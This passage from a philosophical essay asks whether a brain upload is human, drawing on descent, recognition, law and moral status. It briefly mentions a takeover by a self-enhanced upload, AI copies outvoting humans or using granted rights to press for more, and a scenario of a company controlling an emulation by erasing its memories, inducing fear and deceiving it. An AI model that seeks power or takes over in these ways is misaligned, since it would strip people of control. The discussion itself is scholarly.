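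A reader of the post replied that few evolutionary biologists would accept this meaning of "descendant", and that broadening the word does not give people the same reasons to care about these descendants as they have to care about their children. The second point matters more, because Hanson can use the word as he likes. But his sense of it includes novels, so being a descendant in that sense does not make something human. He says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our help most, do least harm to other descendants and are most likely to spread. Ruth's upload does well on the first criterion, but all four are for deciding whom to help and do not establish whether the upload is human.

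### Henrietta Lacks's cells

Wennemann (2016) points out in *The Concept of the Posthuman* that the Greek word *genos* can mean either "kind" or "offspring". Aristotle used it to name the fault of crossing from one kind of thing to another in a scientific proof. The argument from descent is open to the same criticism, because it infers that uploads belong to humankind from the claim that they are humanity's offspring.

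The argument that uploads are human because they descend from humans assumes that any descendant of a human is human. Evolution gives good reason to doubt this. Every species except the first descends from another species, and our own ancestors include fish. If descendants always belonged to their ancestors' species, no new species could have appeared.

Biologists do treat membership of larger groups as inherited. They count birds as dinosaurs because birds descend from dinosaurs, and they count humans as apes for the same reason. A defender of uploads could define humanity in this way, as a founding population and all its descendants. No descendant could then leave the group, but it would also include some unexpected members.

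Henrietta Lacks was a mother of five from Baltimore with an aggressive cervical cancer. In February 1951 a laboratory cultured cells from her tumour, and they doubled in number each day. She died that October, but the cells, known as HeLa, are still dividing. Discover's *No Longer Human* describes how they travelled between laboratories and contaminated other cultures, so some researchers who thought they were studying liver cells were studying hers. All HeLa cells descend from Lacks by unbroken cell division, so their biological connection to her is far more literal than an upload's connection to Ruth.

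In 1991 the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed that HeLa cells were a new species, which they named *Helacyton gartleri*. Van Valen argued that the cells have their own ecological niche, do not mate with humans and evolve separately from us. The marine biologist Richard Strathmann independently made a similar case in a paper that other journals rejected before Van Valen's own journal published it. Critics said that evolution in a petri dish has little to do with evolution in nature. Van Valen answered that organisms adapt to places people have made, such as parks and cities, and that modern corn cannot survive without human help either. Few biologists have adopted the name.

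The case counts against the principle even if the critics are right that HeLa is still human tissue. A HeLa cell would then be human in the sense that a tooth is, but nobody thinks it is a human being. Lacks's cells and her children all descend from her, but only the children are human beings.

### What has to be added to descent

Unlike HeLa cells, an upload has no biological line of descent, but it may have a mind, which they lack. The obvious fix is to count something as human if it comes from a human and also has a human sort of mind. This would include Ruth's upload and exclude HeLa cells, novels and pebbles.

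Thinking like us cannot be a requirement for every member of humanity. Newborns do not have developed minds, and some children never develop one, yet all of them are human from birth. A defender of the descendant view who requires uploads to think enough like us would therefore need a separate rule for children. This would weaken the comparison with offspring, since much of its appeal was that offspring belong without having to pass a test.

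It is also unclear what origin adds when the view already relies so heavily on resemblance. Suppose engineers who had never heard of Ruth built a mind that happened to match her upload exactly. If that mind is human too, descent is unnecessary. Otherwise, the defender has to explain why a difference in history matters so much between two minds that think and feel alike. One explanation is that people are responsible for what they make from themselves, as parents are for their children. That may be true, but being responsible for a creature does not make it human, since dog breeders are also responsible for their puppies.

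### Whether copying is reproduction

A defender of this view could say that scanning a person is a form of reproduction. Reproduction does not require sex, since a cloned sheep has only one genetic parent. It also does not have to rely on the parent's own body, since viruses reproduce using the machinery of the cells they infect. Perhaps a person can likewise reproduce using a laboratory's equipment.

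Ruth's daughter inherited half of Ruth's genes and developed her own mind over many years, whereas the upload has none of Ruth's genes and received a finished mind from the scan. The upload also remembers giving birth to the daughter, who would be its sister if it were Ruth's child.

Hanson writes that ems "reproduce via exact copies", but much of what he describes looks more like one person spreading out than like parents having children. All the copies of one original human form a clan, and the most successful clans each go by a single name, such as "John". Most ems are temporary copies that do a short task and then end. Other ems regard this as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death, and few parents think about their children that way. Child ems are rare, and they are often like celebrities because many later copies will know the details of their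 lives.

His Darwinian definition covers both cases because he counts the future version of a thing as one of its descendants. By this definition, Ruth on Tuesday is a descendant of Ruth on Monday. This may suit a theory of selection, which is about whether a pattern lasts. But it removes the difference between surviving and having a child, and people have separate reasons for thinking that each keeps someone within humanity. The upload cannot be both the original person and her child, so it cannot be human for both reasons.

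The view is also harder to apply to later generations of uploads, which come from other uploads rather than directly from human brains. Moravec expects uploaded minds to exchange memories until each eventually remembers mostly other people's experiences. He also thinks the method should work on dolphins, elephants and whales, whose thoughts and skills could become part of our culture. A mind that combined human and dolphin memories would have ancestors of two species, so its ancestry would not settle whether it was human.

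So even if copying can start an evolving lineage, it lacks most of what makes birth a plausible way of becoming human.

### What writers on extinction mean by "humanity"

People who study the risk of human extinction have to decide what would count as humanity surviving. They disagree sharply about whether humanity would have survived in a world with uploads but no living humans.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as a threat of the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", or of permanent and drastic damage to its potential for desirable development. The definition doesn't mention humans, so a world of uploads alone would count as survival, provided that "life" does not require biology. Nor does it require descent from us, since a world in which humans died out and intelligent octopuses evolved would also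 count. But Bostrom thinks an existential disaster is possible even if intelligent life survives. In a 2002 paper, he listed as one possibility a takeover by a single upload that had made itself vastly more powerful, because its values might leave room for only a small part of what would have been worth having.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his definition should include them. Uploads that could tell right from wrong and act on it would qualify, so humanity in this sense could survive even if no living human bodies remained. His rule resembles the view that descendants count if they have a human sort of mind, but it requires moral agency instead. It therefore includes an AI with a conscience and excludes HeLa cells, which descend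 from a human but are not moral agents. However, Ord is defining a term for a book about risk, and he does not argue that such beings are human in any other sense.

The philosopher Émile Torres separates meanings that other writers often run together. In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes a narrow sense of "humanity", which covers only our species, from a broad one that also covers whatever descendants we might have. Different kinds of extinction follow from this:

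- Terminal extinction happens when our species disappears for good. A world of uploads alone would be a case of it.
- Final extinction happens when our species disappears and leaves no successors. The uploads would prevent this if they counted as successors.
- Normative extinction happens when we leave successors that lack something of great importance, such as consciousness. Whether the uploads would prevent this depends on what they are like.

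Caplan and Hanson could both accept these descriptions. Hanson's rating of 4.9 applies to terminal extinction without final extinction. Caplan, who doubts that ems are conscious, would see the same events as normative extinction as well. Torres also warns that the broad sense lets people say they are working to prevent human extinction while accepting a future in which our species is gone. The claim that humanity must survive is therefore unclear unless the writer says whether a future with only Hanson's ems would be good enough.

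Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as "sentient, conscious and rational entities", and that we should preserve them from extinction. If uploads were sentient, conscious and rational, they would have the features on which this argument is based. But its conclusion is that we should preserve humans, and a world of uploads would not do that unless uploads were human for some other reason.

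### Heirs and members

An heir does not have to belong to the family. A woman can leave her house to her daughter, a friend or a home for stray cats. Italian is likewise an heir of Latin and keeps much of its vocabulary and grammar, but someone who speaks only Italian does not speak Latin.

Uploads would be heirs of humanity even if they were not members of it. They would have our languages, jokes and ongoing debates, and they might inherit our property and take on some of our promises. They would inherit more from us than the robots Moravec had in mind, because each would begin with the memories of a particular human life. So Hanson may be right that we have reason to welcome them, even though Caplan is right that humanity would end with the last biological human.

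An heir can also start out as a member of humanity and later leave. Wennemann discusses the philosopher David Roden, who thinks a "disconnection" from the human makes something posthuman. In Roden's book *Posthuman Life*, posthumans descend from us or our technology but can act independently of the human system of institutions and tools. On that account, ems that worked for human shareholders under human law would still be within the system. If they later built a society that did not depend on ours, they would have left it, although their ancestry would be the same.

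The sociologist Steve Fuller sees a similar risk in Hanson's scenario. In a review that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Fuller says that ems seem to keep their original humanity because they share an evolutionary ancestry with humans. He adds that humans share ancestry with other primates too, yet still set themselves apart from them and treat them badly. Fuller thinks that ems might likewise come to find human needs hard to understand.

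Hanson replied by citing the transporter in *Star Trek*, which works much like Parfit's teletransporter. He says that only half of those who imagine entering it think the person who comes out is them, but nearly everyone who imagines coming out thinks they were the person who went in. People identify more readily with their ancestors than with their descendants. Ruth's upload might therefore feel certain that it belonged to her family and to humanity, while her daughter was not sure of either.

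Descent would not settle their disagreement, and belonging to a family does not always require it. If Ruth had adopted her daughter, the girl would have been just as much a member of the family, because Ruth took her in and a court agreed. People could perhaps admit an upload to humanity in the same way, whatever its origin.

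## The view that membership depends on recognition by communities and law

The word "human" may work like "daughter" in an adoptive family, where a shared life counts for more than blood. When someone protests that a prisoner is a human being and should be treated like one, they are reminding the guards that they share a life with him, not reporting a biological discovery. On this view, Ruth's upload could be human in the moral and political sense if it had a place in that shared life, whatever it was made of.

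The comparison with adoption is limited, because a court's order makes a child someone's daughter, but no court made the prisoner human. Anyone who holds this view has to decide whether recognition creates membership of humanity or acknowledges membership that already exists.

### A life among other people

In *The Importance of Being Human* (1991), the philosopher Cora Diamond argues that "human being" has a moral meaning that biology does not give it and no list of capacities can replace. People form this idea through imagination, as they take an interest in one another's lives and how those lives turn out. A woman with a severe cognitive disability may never speak or reason, but she is still a fellow human being. She has a human life to lead, and others can see her misfortune as one that might have been theirs.

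An upload has a stronger claim to membership on Diamond's account than on any biological one, though she was not writing about software. Ruth's upload speaks the language Ruth learned from her mother. It knows why nobody at Christmas mentions her brother's first marriage, and it would want to visit a particular grave. Even if Ruth died and the upload is someone new, it can draw only on a human past. An AI designed from scratch would have no such past, even if it spoke better English.

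The upload's future is less like ours. In *A Christmas Carol*, Dickens called people "fellow-passengers to the grave", and much human fellowship comes from facing the same illnesses, losses and death. An upload with a backup in another city has less to fear from an accident. It never needs to eat, and someone could pause it for a century. But it depends on other people for electricity as completely as a patient in intensive care does, and they can delete it. Its story could be that of a human being who has undergone something unprecedented, or of a new sort of creature that began with a human being's memories. Diamond's account offers no rule for choosing between these stories, and people who had known Ruth might disagree in good faith.

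In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams defended humans' special concern for one another without claiming that humans matter from the point of view of the universe. He thought that they matter to us, and that "she's a human being" can be a reason to help someone without needing further justification. He imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. If some humans were convinced and wanted to help the aliens, Williams thought the question to ask those people would be "Which side are you on?" Christopher Grau has since defended this kind of loyalty to the species.

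Ruth's upload would almost certainly take our side, since it would be thinking of her grandchildren, but a friendly alien could do the same without becoming human. Williams took for granted who "we" are, which is the point in dispute with uploads. If Ruth's daughter includes the upload in "we" and Ruth's son-in-law does not, appealing to loyalty will not help, because they disagree about who is owed it.

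### Whether other people can make the upload Ruth

Recognition might also determine who the upload is. Bamford and Danaher (2017) argue in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* that personal identity is largely a social construct, and that whether someone survives uploading therefore depends partly on what the people around them do and believe.

Bamford and Danaher distinguish two ways in which society can construct something. A wristwatch is causally constructed because a society designed and made it, but it would still be a wristwatch if that society collapsed. Being British Prime Minister is constitutively constructed. She holds the office only while people accept the procedure that put her there, so these social facts are part of what being Prime Minister is. They think both kinds of construction apply to personal identity. Ruth's own sense of being a single continuing self is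 mainly a causal product of her upbringing and relationships. Seen from the outside, being Ruth is a bundle of roles, rights and duties that exists mainly because other people collectively believe in it.

Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. The fourteenth was born in 1935, and two years later Tibetan Buddhists recognised him as the reincarnation of the thirteenth. By accepted methods, searchers check, among other things, whether a child can identify his predecessor's possessions and recognise people who were close to him. If several candidates remain, the searchers may choose between them by divination with balls of dough. The predecessor's disciples then bring the child up in his traditions, and he absorbs stories about the earlier life until some of them work like memories. Bamford and Danaher do not believe in reincarnation themselves, but they use the case because it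 is a society in which one identity passes between bodies without any technology.

Bamford and Danaher also compare two men with severe amnesia. Scott Bolzan lost his memories, but people who knew him helped him take up his old identity again. Benjaman Kyle had no one to do this and had to build a new identity. Bamford and Danaher infer that other people's memories store part of who someone is. If they are right, even a perfect scan of Ruth's brain would miss the part of her stored in her daughter's memories, though her daughter could supply it by talking to the upload.

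The two authors disagree about how far to take this. One holds that there is no truth about who someone is beyond beliefs about it. The other suspects that this leaves something out, since a hermit who had lived alone since birth would presumably still have some identity, if a thin one.

Their paper ends with five things that would make people more willing to accept that someone had survived the procedure. The first is how much information about the person is preserved, and Ruth's upload carries a great deal if the scan was complete. The second is resemblance, which would be stronger in a robot with her face than in a voice from a loudspeaker. The third is a short gap in time, because friendships lapse and the world changes while a person is absent. An upload could rejoin Ruth's family a month after the funeral, but after eighty years nobody would remember her. The last two are bodily continuity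 and gradual change. Ruth's upload does badly on both, since no part of her body continued and the change happened all at once. Moravec's gradual replacement would do much better.

The argument is convincing about social roles. If Ruth's family, bank and church all treat the upload as Ruth, then it is Ruth for the purposes of family life, banking and church. The argument is less convincing about survival. The Dalai Lama's upbringing explains why he believes that he continues an earlier life, but it does not show that he does. The Tibetan searchers would also reject the social theory of what they are doing, because they test the children in the belief that there is a right answer and that they could get it wrong.

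Bamford and Danaher write about identity and decline to judge whether the practices they describe are good or bad. Their argument still bears on membership of humanity, because only human beings have ever held Ruth's roles. People who accepted the upload as a mother and a voter would in effect accept it as human too. They could also accept it as human without accepting it as Ruth, by taking it in as a new family member.

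### Communities that wrongly excluded people

In 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* that Black Americans, enslaved or free, could not be citizens. If recognition created membership of humanity, a society that refused to recognise some people could never be mistaken about whether they were members. Abolitionists would have been asking slave-owners for a favour, even though they thought they were pointing out a wrong.

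American legal history supports this objection. Forrest, writing in the Yale Law Journal Forum, notes that the country has never had one definition of a legal person, and that the status has varied with gender, race and national origin. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, contends that a company's ownership of an AI system is no argument against the AI's being a person by nature, just as ownership was no argument when slave-owners used it. Likewise, legal title to the hardware running Ruth's upload would show who could sell the machine but nothing about the upload itself.

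The best answer is to base membership on shared life and treat official recognition as something that can lag behind it. Slave-owners gave orders in a common language, left their children in enslaved women's care and put enslaved people on trial for crimes. Several states made it illegal to teach enslaved people to read, which lawmakers would have had no reason to do unless they knew enslaved people could learn. The owners' daily conduct showed that they knew they were living with human beings, even though their laws denied it. If Ruth's daughter had consulted the upload about her children every week for ten years, a court that called it a piece of equipment might be making the same sort of mistake.

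But this answer makes membership depend on having company. Suppose the laboratory sold the upload to a firm that kept it on a sealed server answering insurance queries and allowed it no other contact with people. It would have no shared life, and so apparently a weaker claim to be human, because its owners had mistreated it. Nobody reasons this way about a child whose kidnapper raised her in a cellar. We say that he kept her from a life that was rightfully hers. To say the same of the upload, we need a reason why it was entitled to that life. If the upload is Ruth, the seventy years it remembers would be a reason. If it is someone new, the reason would have to be that it is able to live among people, and its claim would then rest on its capacities rather than on recognition.

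Communities can also include things by mistake. The model trained on Ruth's letters could call her daughter every Sunday and remember the grandchildren's birthdays. The daughter might come to rely on the calls even though the model might experience nothing. If a place in a family's routine were enough for membership, the model would be as human as the upload. So recognition has to depend on something about the being itself, and on the most plausible version of the view this includes having a mind.

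Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, treats membership as a question of whom to admit. Agar criticised him and other transhumanists in *Humanity's End*, and Hughes still supports the gradual, democratic enhancement of human beings. But he now thinks that Agar's fears are justified about "completely alien machine minds", and calls for a strict immigration policy towards them. Ruth's upload fits neither category, because it was made suddenly and its mind is not alien. The immigration metaphor also assumes that membership is a state's to grant, which is part of what is in dispute. The power to refuse someone a visa does not include the power to decide whether they are human, and people who say that uploads are human think no official should have that discretion.

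### What people say about uploads now

If membership depends even partly on recognition, it matters whether people would recognise uploads as members. Most people have never had a reason to think about uploads, but the small number of professionals in biostasis have. Biostasis is the preservation of people after legal death in the hope that someone will be able to revive them.

For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 46 such people and received 22 replies. They asked what respondents thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming a complete emulation done as well as possible. They asked anyone who did not want biostasis to imagine how a particular person who had signed up for it would answer.

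| Would emulation be revival and allow continuity of experience? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

So 73 per cent at least leaned towards calling it revival and 23 per cent leaned the other way. McKenzie and colleagues doubt how much their question shows. It combined "mostly" and "fully" in a single answer, which most respondents chose, and they would consider separating the two in another survey. Some people may also have said yes with conditions in mind, such as a very faithful copy or hardware built like a brain. The sample came from the speakers at a biostasis conference and their professional networks, so it probably leans towards optimism, and with 22 respondents one changed answer would move the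 result by almost five points. Respondents were also told to answer for an acquaintance, so the totals may mix their own opinions with their guesses about someone else's.

Other groups are more evenly divided. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of cryonicists, about half of whom thought an emulation of them would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a poll of philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, in which 40.1 per cent thought the traveller dies and 35.2 per cent thought he survives. In the earlier survey that Chalmers used, from 2009, more philosophers thought he survives than thought he dies.

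These questions are all about survival, and none covers whether the respondent would still be human. Someone could expect to wake up in a computer and also expect to be no longer human. One practitioner commented that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would say it had survived, because the original would say so, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be upset to learn what it was running on. This matters for any community deciding what to do with an upload. If Ruth had believed in the procedure, her upload's confidence that it is Ruth would be a sign of good copying but poor evidence of anything else.

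Surveys of the general public mostly concern AI. The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, collected 3,500 responses from American adults in surveys in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on building it. The institute has also asked how much moral concern people feel for exact digital copies of human brains. But people can feel moral concern for something without recognising it as human, as most do for dogs.

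Experiments on uploading have tended to measure approval of the technology. The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who knew more science fiction approved of it more, and that people more sensitive to sexual disgust condemned it more. These results help explain why reactions to uploads vary, but a person can condemn a procedure and still regard whoever it produces as human, as many people do with human cloning.

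For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people with relevant expertise to forecast how society would respond to computers capable of experience. The experts rated brain simulations as the systems most likely to be able to have experiences. They expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within a decade of the first digital mind, but only limited support for full civil rights. For those two forecasts they had to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system, so they were not predicting how people would treat an upload. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably contained too many people who think digital minds are likely and important. An upload might get more sympathy than a new AI because of its family's attachment, but there is little evidence either way.

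### The "human family" and the moment of birth

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, seems at first to leave room for uploads. Its preamble speaks of the equal rights of "all members of the human family", and families can admit new members. Article 1 states that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights" and "endowed with reason and conscience". The Declaration does not define "human being" or "human family", and Article 1 does not mention genes.

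The word "born" in Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a weak reason to exclude an upload that has reason and conscience. The French revolutionaries used similar words in 1789 to say that people's freedom is inherent and does not come from a king, and the drafters of 1948 were making the same sort of claim. A child from an artificial womb would not lose her rights because she was not "born" in the usual sense. A more serious difficulty is that in 1948 "human being" ordinarily meant a living member of the species, and nothing suggests that the drafters meant anyone else. The Declaration is also not a treaty, although the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which is one, repeats the phrase about the human family.

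Article 6 of the Declaration gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law. This right makes sense only if people belong to humanity before any state recognises them. The Declaration therefore fits the version of the view in which recognition acknowledges a membership that already exists. It leaves open whether Ruth's upload is a member.

US federal law is more specific about birth. Under section 8 of title 1 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in 2002, the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in federal law include every infant of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive, as shown by signs such as breathing, a heartbeat or the movement of voluntary muscles after leaving the mother. Ruth's upload is not an infant and was never born, so the section does not cover it. But the word "include" does not limit these terms to newborns, and another section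 in the same title extends "person" to corporations. These definitions thus give the upload no status, without ruling out that Congress might give it one.

### Ruth's legal death

Suppose Ruth died in the United States. Most states follow the Uniform Determination of Death Act or a similar law, under which a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. A doctor pronounced Ruth dead before the laboratory began its work, and slicing her brain would have met the brain criterion in any case. Her marriage ended when she died, and her property passed under her will.

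Her lawyer could argue that the loss was not irreversible, because her mind is running again, but this argument is weak, though ingenious. The statutory test concerns the functions of a body and a brain, and those functions have not returned. Even if Ruth herself has returned, that would not change the result, because the test covers only her organs.

Even someone who is undoubtedly human can have trouble reversing a legal declaration of death. Donald Miller, an Ohio man who had disappeared in the 1980s, came home to find that a court had declared him dead. In 2013 he asked a judge to reverse the ruling. The judge could see that Miller was alive but refused because the state's three-year limit for such requests had passed. An upload would have a harder case, because it would have no body, birth certificate or living person's identity documents, and its opponents would deny that it was anyone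 at all.

The upload would be somebody's property. The computer would belong to the laboratory or to whoever had bought it, and the contract Ruth signed would probably decide who controlled the data. She could have left money in her will to keep the machine running, but not to the upload itself, because under present law only a person can inherit.

### State laws against AI personhood

Some American legislatures have acted before any court had to consider the matter. The Idaho Legislature acted first with *House Bill 720* (2022), which denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. As codified in the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), the law preserves the status of companies and other bodies that the state already treated as legal persons. Utah followed in 2024. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls these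 laws "nonpersonhood statutes", sees them as a backlash against campaigns on behalf of animals, nature and sentient AI, and expects more such debates.

Utah's law is the stricter and more detailed of the two. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* chapter (2024) defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. It forbids courts, the legislature, local councils and rule-making agencies from granting or recognising the legal personhood of a list of things that includes artificial intelligence and weather. The ban covers the rights of both individuals and other legal persons, so a judge could not give the upload legal personhood by treating it like a company.

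Neither legislature mentioned uploads, so whether the laws cover them depends on three phrases. The first is "artificial intelligence", which the Utah chapter leaves undefined. A lawyer for the upload could argue that its intelligence is natural, since it is Ruth's, and that only its hardware is artificial. A 2020 federal law gives this argument some support, because it defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", and no one defined the upload's objectives, except perhaps Ruth. But people ordinarily call a thinking computer program an AI, and a judge in Idaho or Utah would probably do the same.

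The second phrase, "inanimate object", appears in both laws and plainly covers a computer or a robot. The upload's lawyer would have to reply that her client is the mind and the robot is only its body, which would be a strange argument to make in a state court. The last phrase appears only in Utah's law, which ends its list with any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being. Domains are the broadest groups into which biologists sort living things, and software belongs to none of them, so this phrase does not cover the upload.

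| | Is it a member of *Homo sapiens*? | Likely result in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as a hybrid | Yes | A legal person, whatever hardware is in her head |
| Ruth's upload, on a computer or in a robot | No | Barred, as artificial intelligence or an inanimate object |
| A human body grown in a laboratory and given Ruth's scan | Probably | Probably not barred |
| A model trained on Ruth's letters | No | Barred as artificial intelligence |

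The hybrid's position is secure only while her body lives. If the devices kept running after it died, Utah's courts would stop treating her as a legal person and start treating her as an object, although she might have continued thinking and speaking without interruption.

Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, examined the legislative history in both states and questioned two of the legislators involved. She concludes that the legislators base personhood on genetics, an idea carried over from laws that protect embryos. Representative Brooks of Utah told her that AI might eventually show human-like features and would still not be a person. By that reasoning, Ruth's upload would not be a person however closely it resembled her. Kalantry objects that the legislators are inconsistent, because both states also treat corporations, which have no genes, as legal persons. The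 legislators could answer that corporate personhood is a convenience and that their principle is about human beings, but they would then need another reason why an upload could never be granted personhood for convenience too.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the Utah law in court. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the group argues that the statute is vague and unconstitutional on its face. An upload would illustrate the vagueness well, because much depends on a term that the legislature never defined.

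### Natural and juristic persons

Corporations can be persons because lawyers use the word in two senses, which Hoel and Aguirre (2026) explain in their working paper *The Rights Monster*. A natural person has rights because of what she is, and nobody may take them away. A juristic person, such as a company, has some of the same rights for practical convenience. Historians traditionally credit the idea of a *persona ficta*, or fictional person, to a commentary that Pope Innocent IV wrote around 1250. He allowed that a monastery could hold certain rights, but they differed in kind from those of a man or woman because a monastery had no soul.

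Hoel and Aguirre oppose both natural and juristic personhood for AI. They count at least four states that already prohibit AI personhood, and consider the situation unstable. They argue that to be a natural person, an AI would need a unified consciousness that lasts over time and includes real happiness and suffering. They think today's artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they had would be the wrong kind, partly because the leading systems increasingly operate as swarms. On juristic personhood, they predict that AI systems would use any rights they received to press for more.

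They write about systems like ChatGPT, and none of the paper's section headings refers to uploads. But an upload comes much closer to meeting their requirement than a chatbot does. If it is conscious at all, it would presumably have one stream of experience, attached to one personality, with Ruth's capacity for joy and misery. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), a post introducing the paper, Hoel says it would be inappropriate to rule out personhood for AI merely because of silicon. So on their criteria, an upload's material does not disqualify it. Their argument about current neural networks may not apply to uploads either, since an emulation's design comes from a brain.

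Their worry about power does apply to uploads. Hoel points out that anyone who can copy an AI could use the copies to outvote every human being. Uploads are just as easy to copy, so one citizen could branch into a million voters with the same opinions and equal claims to the same house. One remedy in *The Rights Monster* is to keep AI systems under the control of natural persons. This may be sensible for a chatbot, but if Ruth's upload had her mind and counted as an AI, it would give somebody else permanent control over an adult woman.

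A company could meet some of the upload's needs without anyone having to decide what the upload is. Ruth's daughter could set one up to own the hardware, pay for electricity and sue anyone who damaged it. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a form of company that an AI agent would run by itself, and an upload might one day run its own. But the company would only be protecting its property, and its right to recover repair costs would protect the upload much less than a right not to be deleted.

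The legal scholar Jessica Berg's theory, which Kalantry adopts, could offer the upload more. Berg reserves natural personhood for beings that are biologically human and born alive. Anything else may become a juridical person (her term for a juristic one) if it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or if its personhood would benefit natural persons and society. A conscious upload would qualify on the first ground and might qualify on the second, since Ruth's daughter has an interest in its survival. But on Berg's theory, its rights must give way where they conflict with those of natural persons. Kalantry thinks today's AI fails both tests, and notes that no court has yet granted an AI personhood.

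### A single legal identity for a person and her copy

The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt would let the upload keep Ruth's status. In *Virtually Human* (2014), she argues that a person and their "mindclone", a software version built from their recordings, writings and answers to questions, should be one legal person with a single identity that continues when the body dies. Mindclones are closer to person-trained models than to uploads, but the proposal suits an upload at least as well, because a scan captures more of the person.

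If a legislature adopted this rule, Ruth would not be legally dead. Her upload would keep her house, her debts and her one vote. It would also meet Berg's requirement for a natural person indirectly, because it would legally be Ruth, who was biologically human and born alive. The rule would also remove the danger of a million new voters, because all the copies would share one identity and one vote.

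The rule would not tell the copies how to cast their shared vote. Copies that had lived apart for ten years might support different parties, and each would be bound by contracts that the others had signed. The rule would also deprive Ruth's daughter of her inheritance, which gives her a reason to deny that the voice on the telephone is her mother. The company that ran the software would have the opposite interest, because it could train a model to sound like a rich client and then claim the client's estate. A court would need a standard for how much of Ruth a copy must retain, and relatives and software companies would be unreliable witnesses on whether a copy met it.

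## Whether being human matters once a digital mind can think and feel

Suppose a technician is about to delete Ruth's upload to free up server space, and the upload asks him to stop. If it can think and feel, deletion would take away everything it hopes for, which seems reason enough to leave it alone. He would be giving a strange reply if he said that biologists do not count software as *Homo sapiens*, or that Utah's legislature has refused to treat it as a person, so perhaps nobody needs to decide whether the upload is human.

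### The case that membership is redundant

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, develop this thought into what they call the No-Relevant-Difference Argument:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
2. Some possible AIs do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
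3. So some possible AIs deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings do.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue that two beings can differ in moral status only if there is a relevant difference between them, and that some possible AIs would have no such difference from humans. These AIs could reason much as people do and would have a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. Anyone who rejects the first premise has to accept that morality can favour one being over another for no reason. The argument deliberately leaves open which differences are relevant, so a follower of Kant can say reason and a utilitarian can say pleasure and pain. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare it to familiar arguments against racism and sexism, which work without a theory of what gives people moral status because, whatever it is, the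 races and sexes do not differ in it.

The conclusion is about possible AIs, so it does not yet cover Ruth's upload. To extend it to the upload, we would need the second premise to be that the upload does not differ from Ruth in any relevant respect. People who think software cannot be conscious will deny this, and the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. People who grant that the upload thinks and feels as Ruth did must name a difference that would justify treating it worse. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this the Difference Test.

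The most obvious difference is that the upload is not a living organism. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, and that a being's body matters only through its effects on these. They imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains, or were assembled from raw materials as infants, and neither they nor their friends know it. If the truth came out about a colleague, it would be cruel to stop giving her full moral concern. The example is persuasive, but it is easier to accept because the colleague already has a place in society, which an upload on a laboratory server may not have.

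Another difference is that people can copy an upload. Schwitzgebel and Garza agree that this could affect what people owe it. If one being splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, that seems less tragic than the death of someone unique. But Schwitzgebel and Garza also describe an eighty-year-old woman with ten years left to live and an artificial twin with a thousand, alike in every other relevant way. Losing the twin is arguably worse. So if Ruth's upload had no backup and could run for centuries, deleting it might be a greater loss than Ruth's own death at seventy.

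The laboratory might also argue that it may end the upload's existence because it created the upload. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare this to a couple, Ana and Vijay, who raise a happy son until he is nine and then kill him painlessly so that they can afford a boat. They would never have had him if they had expected to pay for eighteen years, and his life was good, but nobody would accept this as a defence.

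They also apply the gradual replacement argument to rights. Nobody loses rights by getting an artificial limb, or presumably a small artificial brain part, so the wholly artificial being at the end of the process would have the same rights as the original person. Unlike Chalmers's version, this argument does not require the original person to have survived.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, by the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad, gives a more detailed example set in 2080. A company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is not a copy of any one person, so nobody could argue that she is human because she survived a scan. Her thinking is barely coherent at first, then resembles dreaming or psychosis, and eventually becomes as capable as an ordinary adult's. To make her safe and useful, the company erases her memories,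 induces fear until she stops having unwanted thoughts, tricks her into believing she has escaped, and deletes many of her copies.

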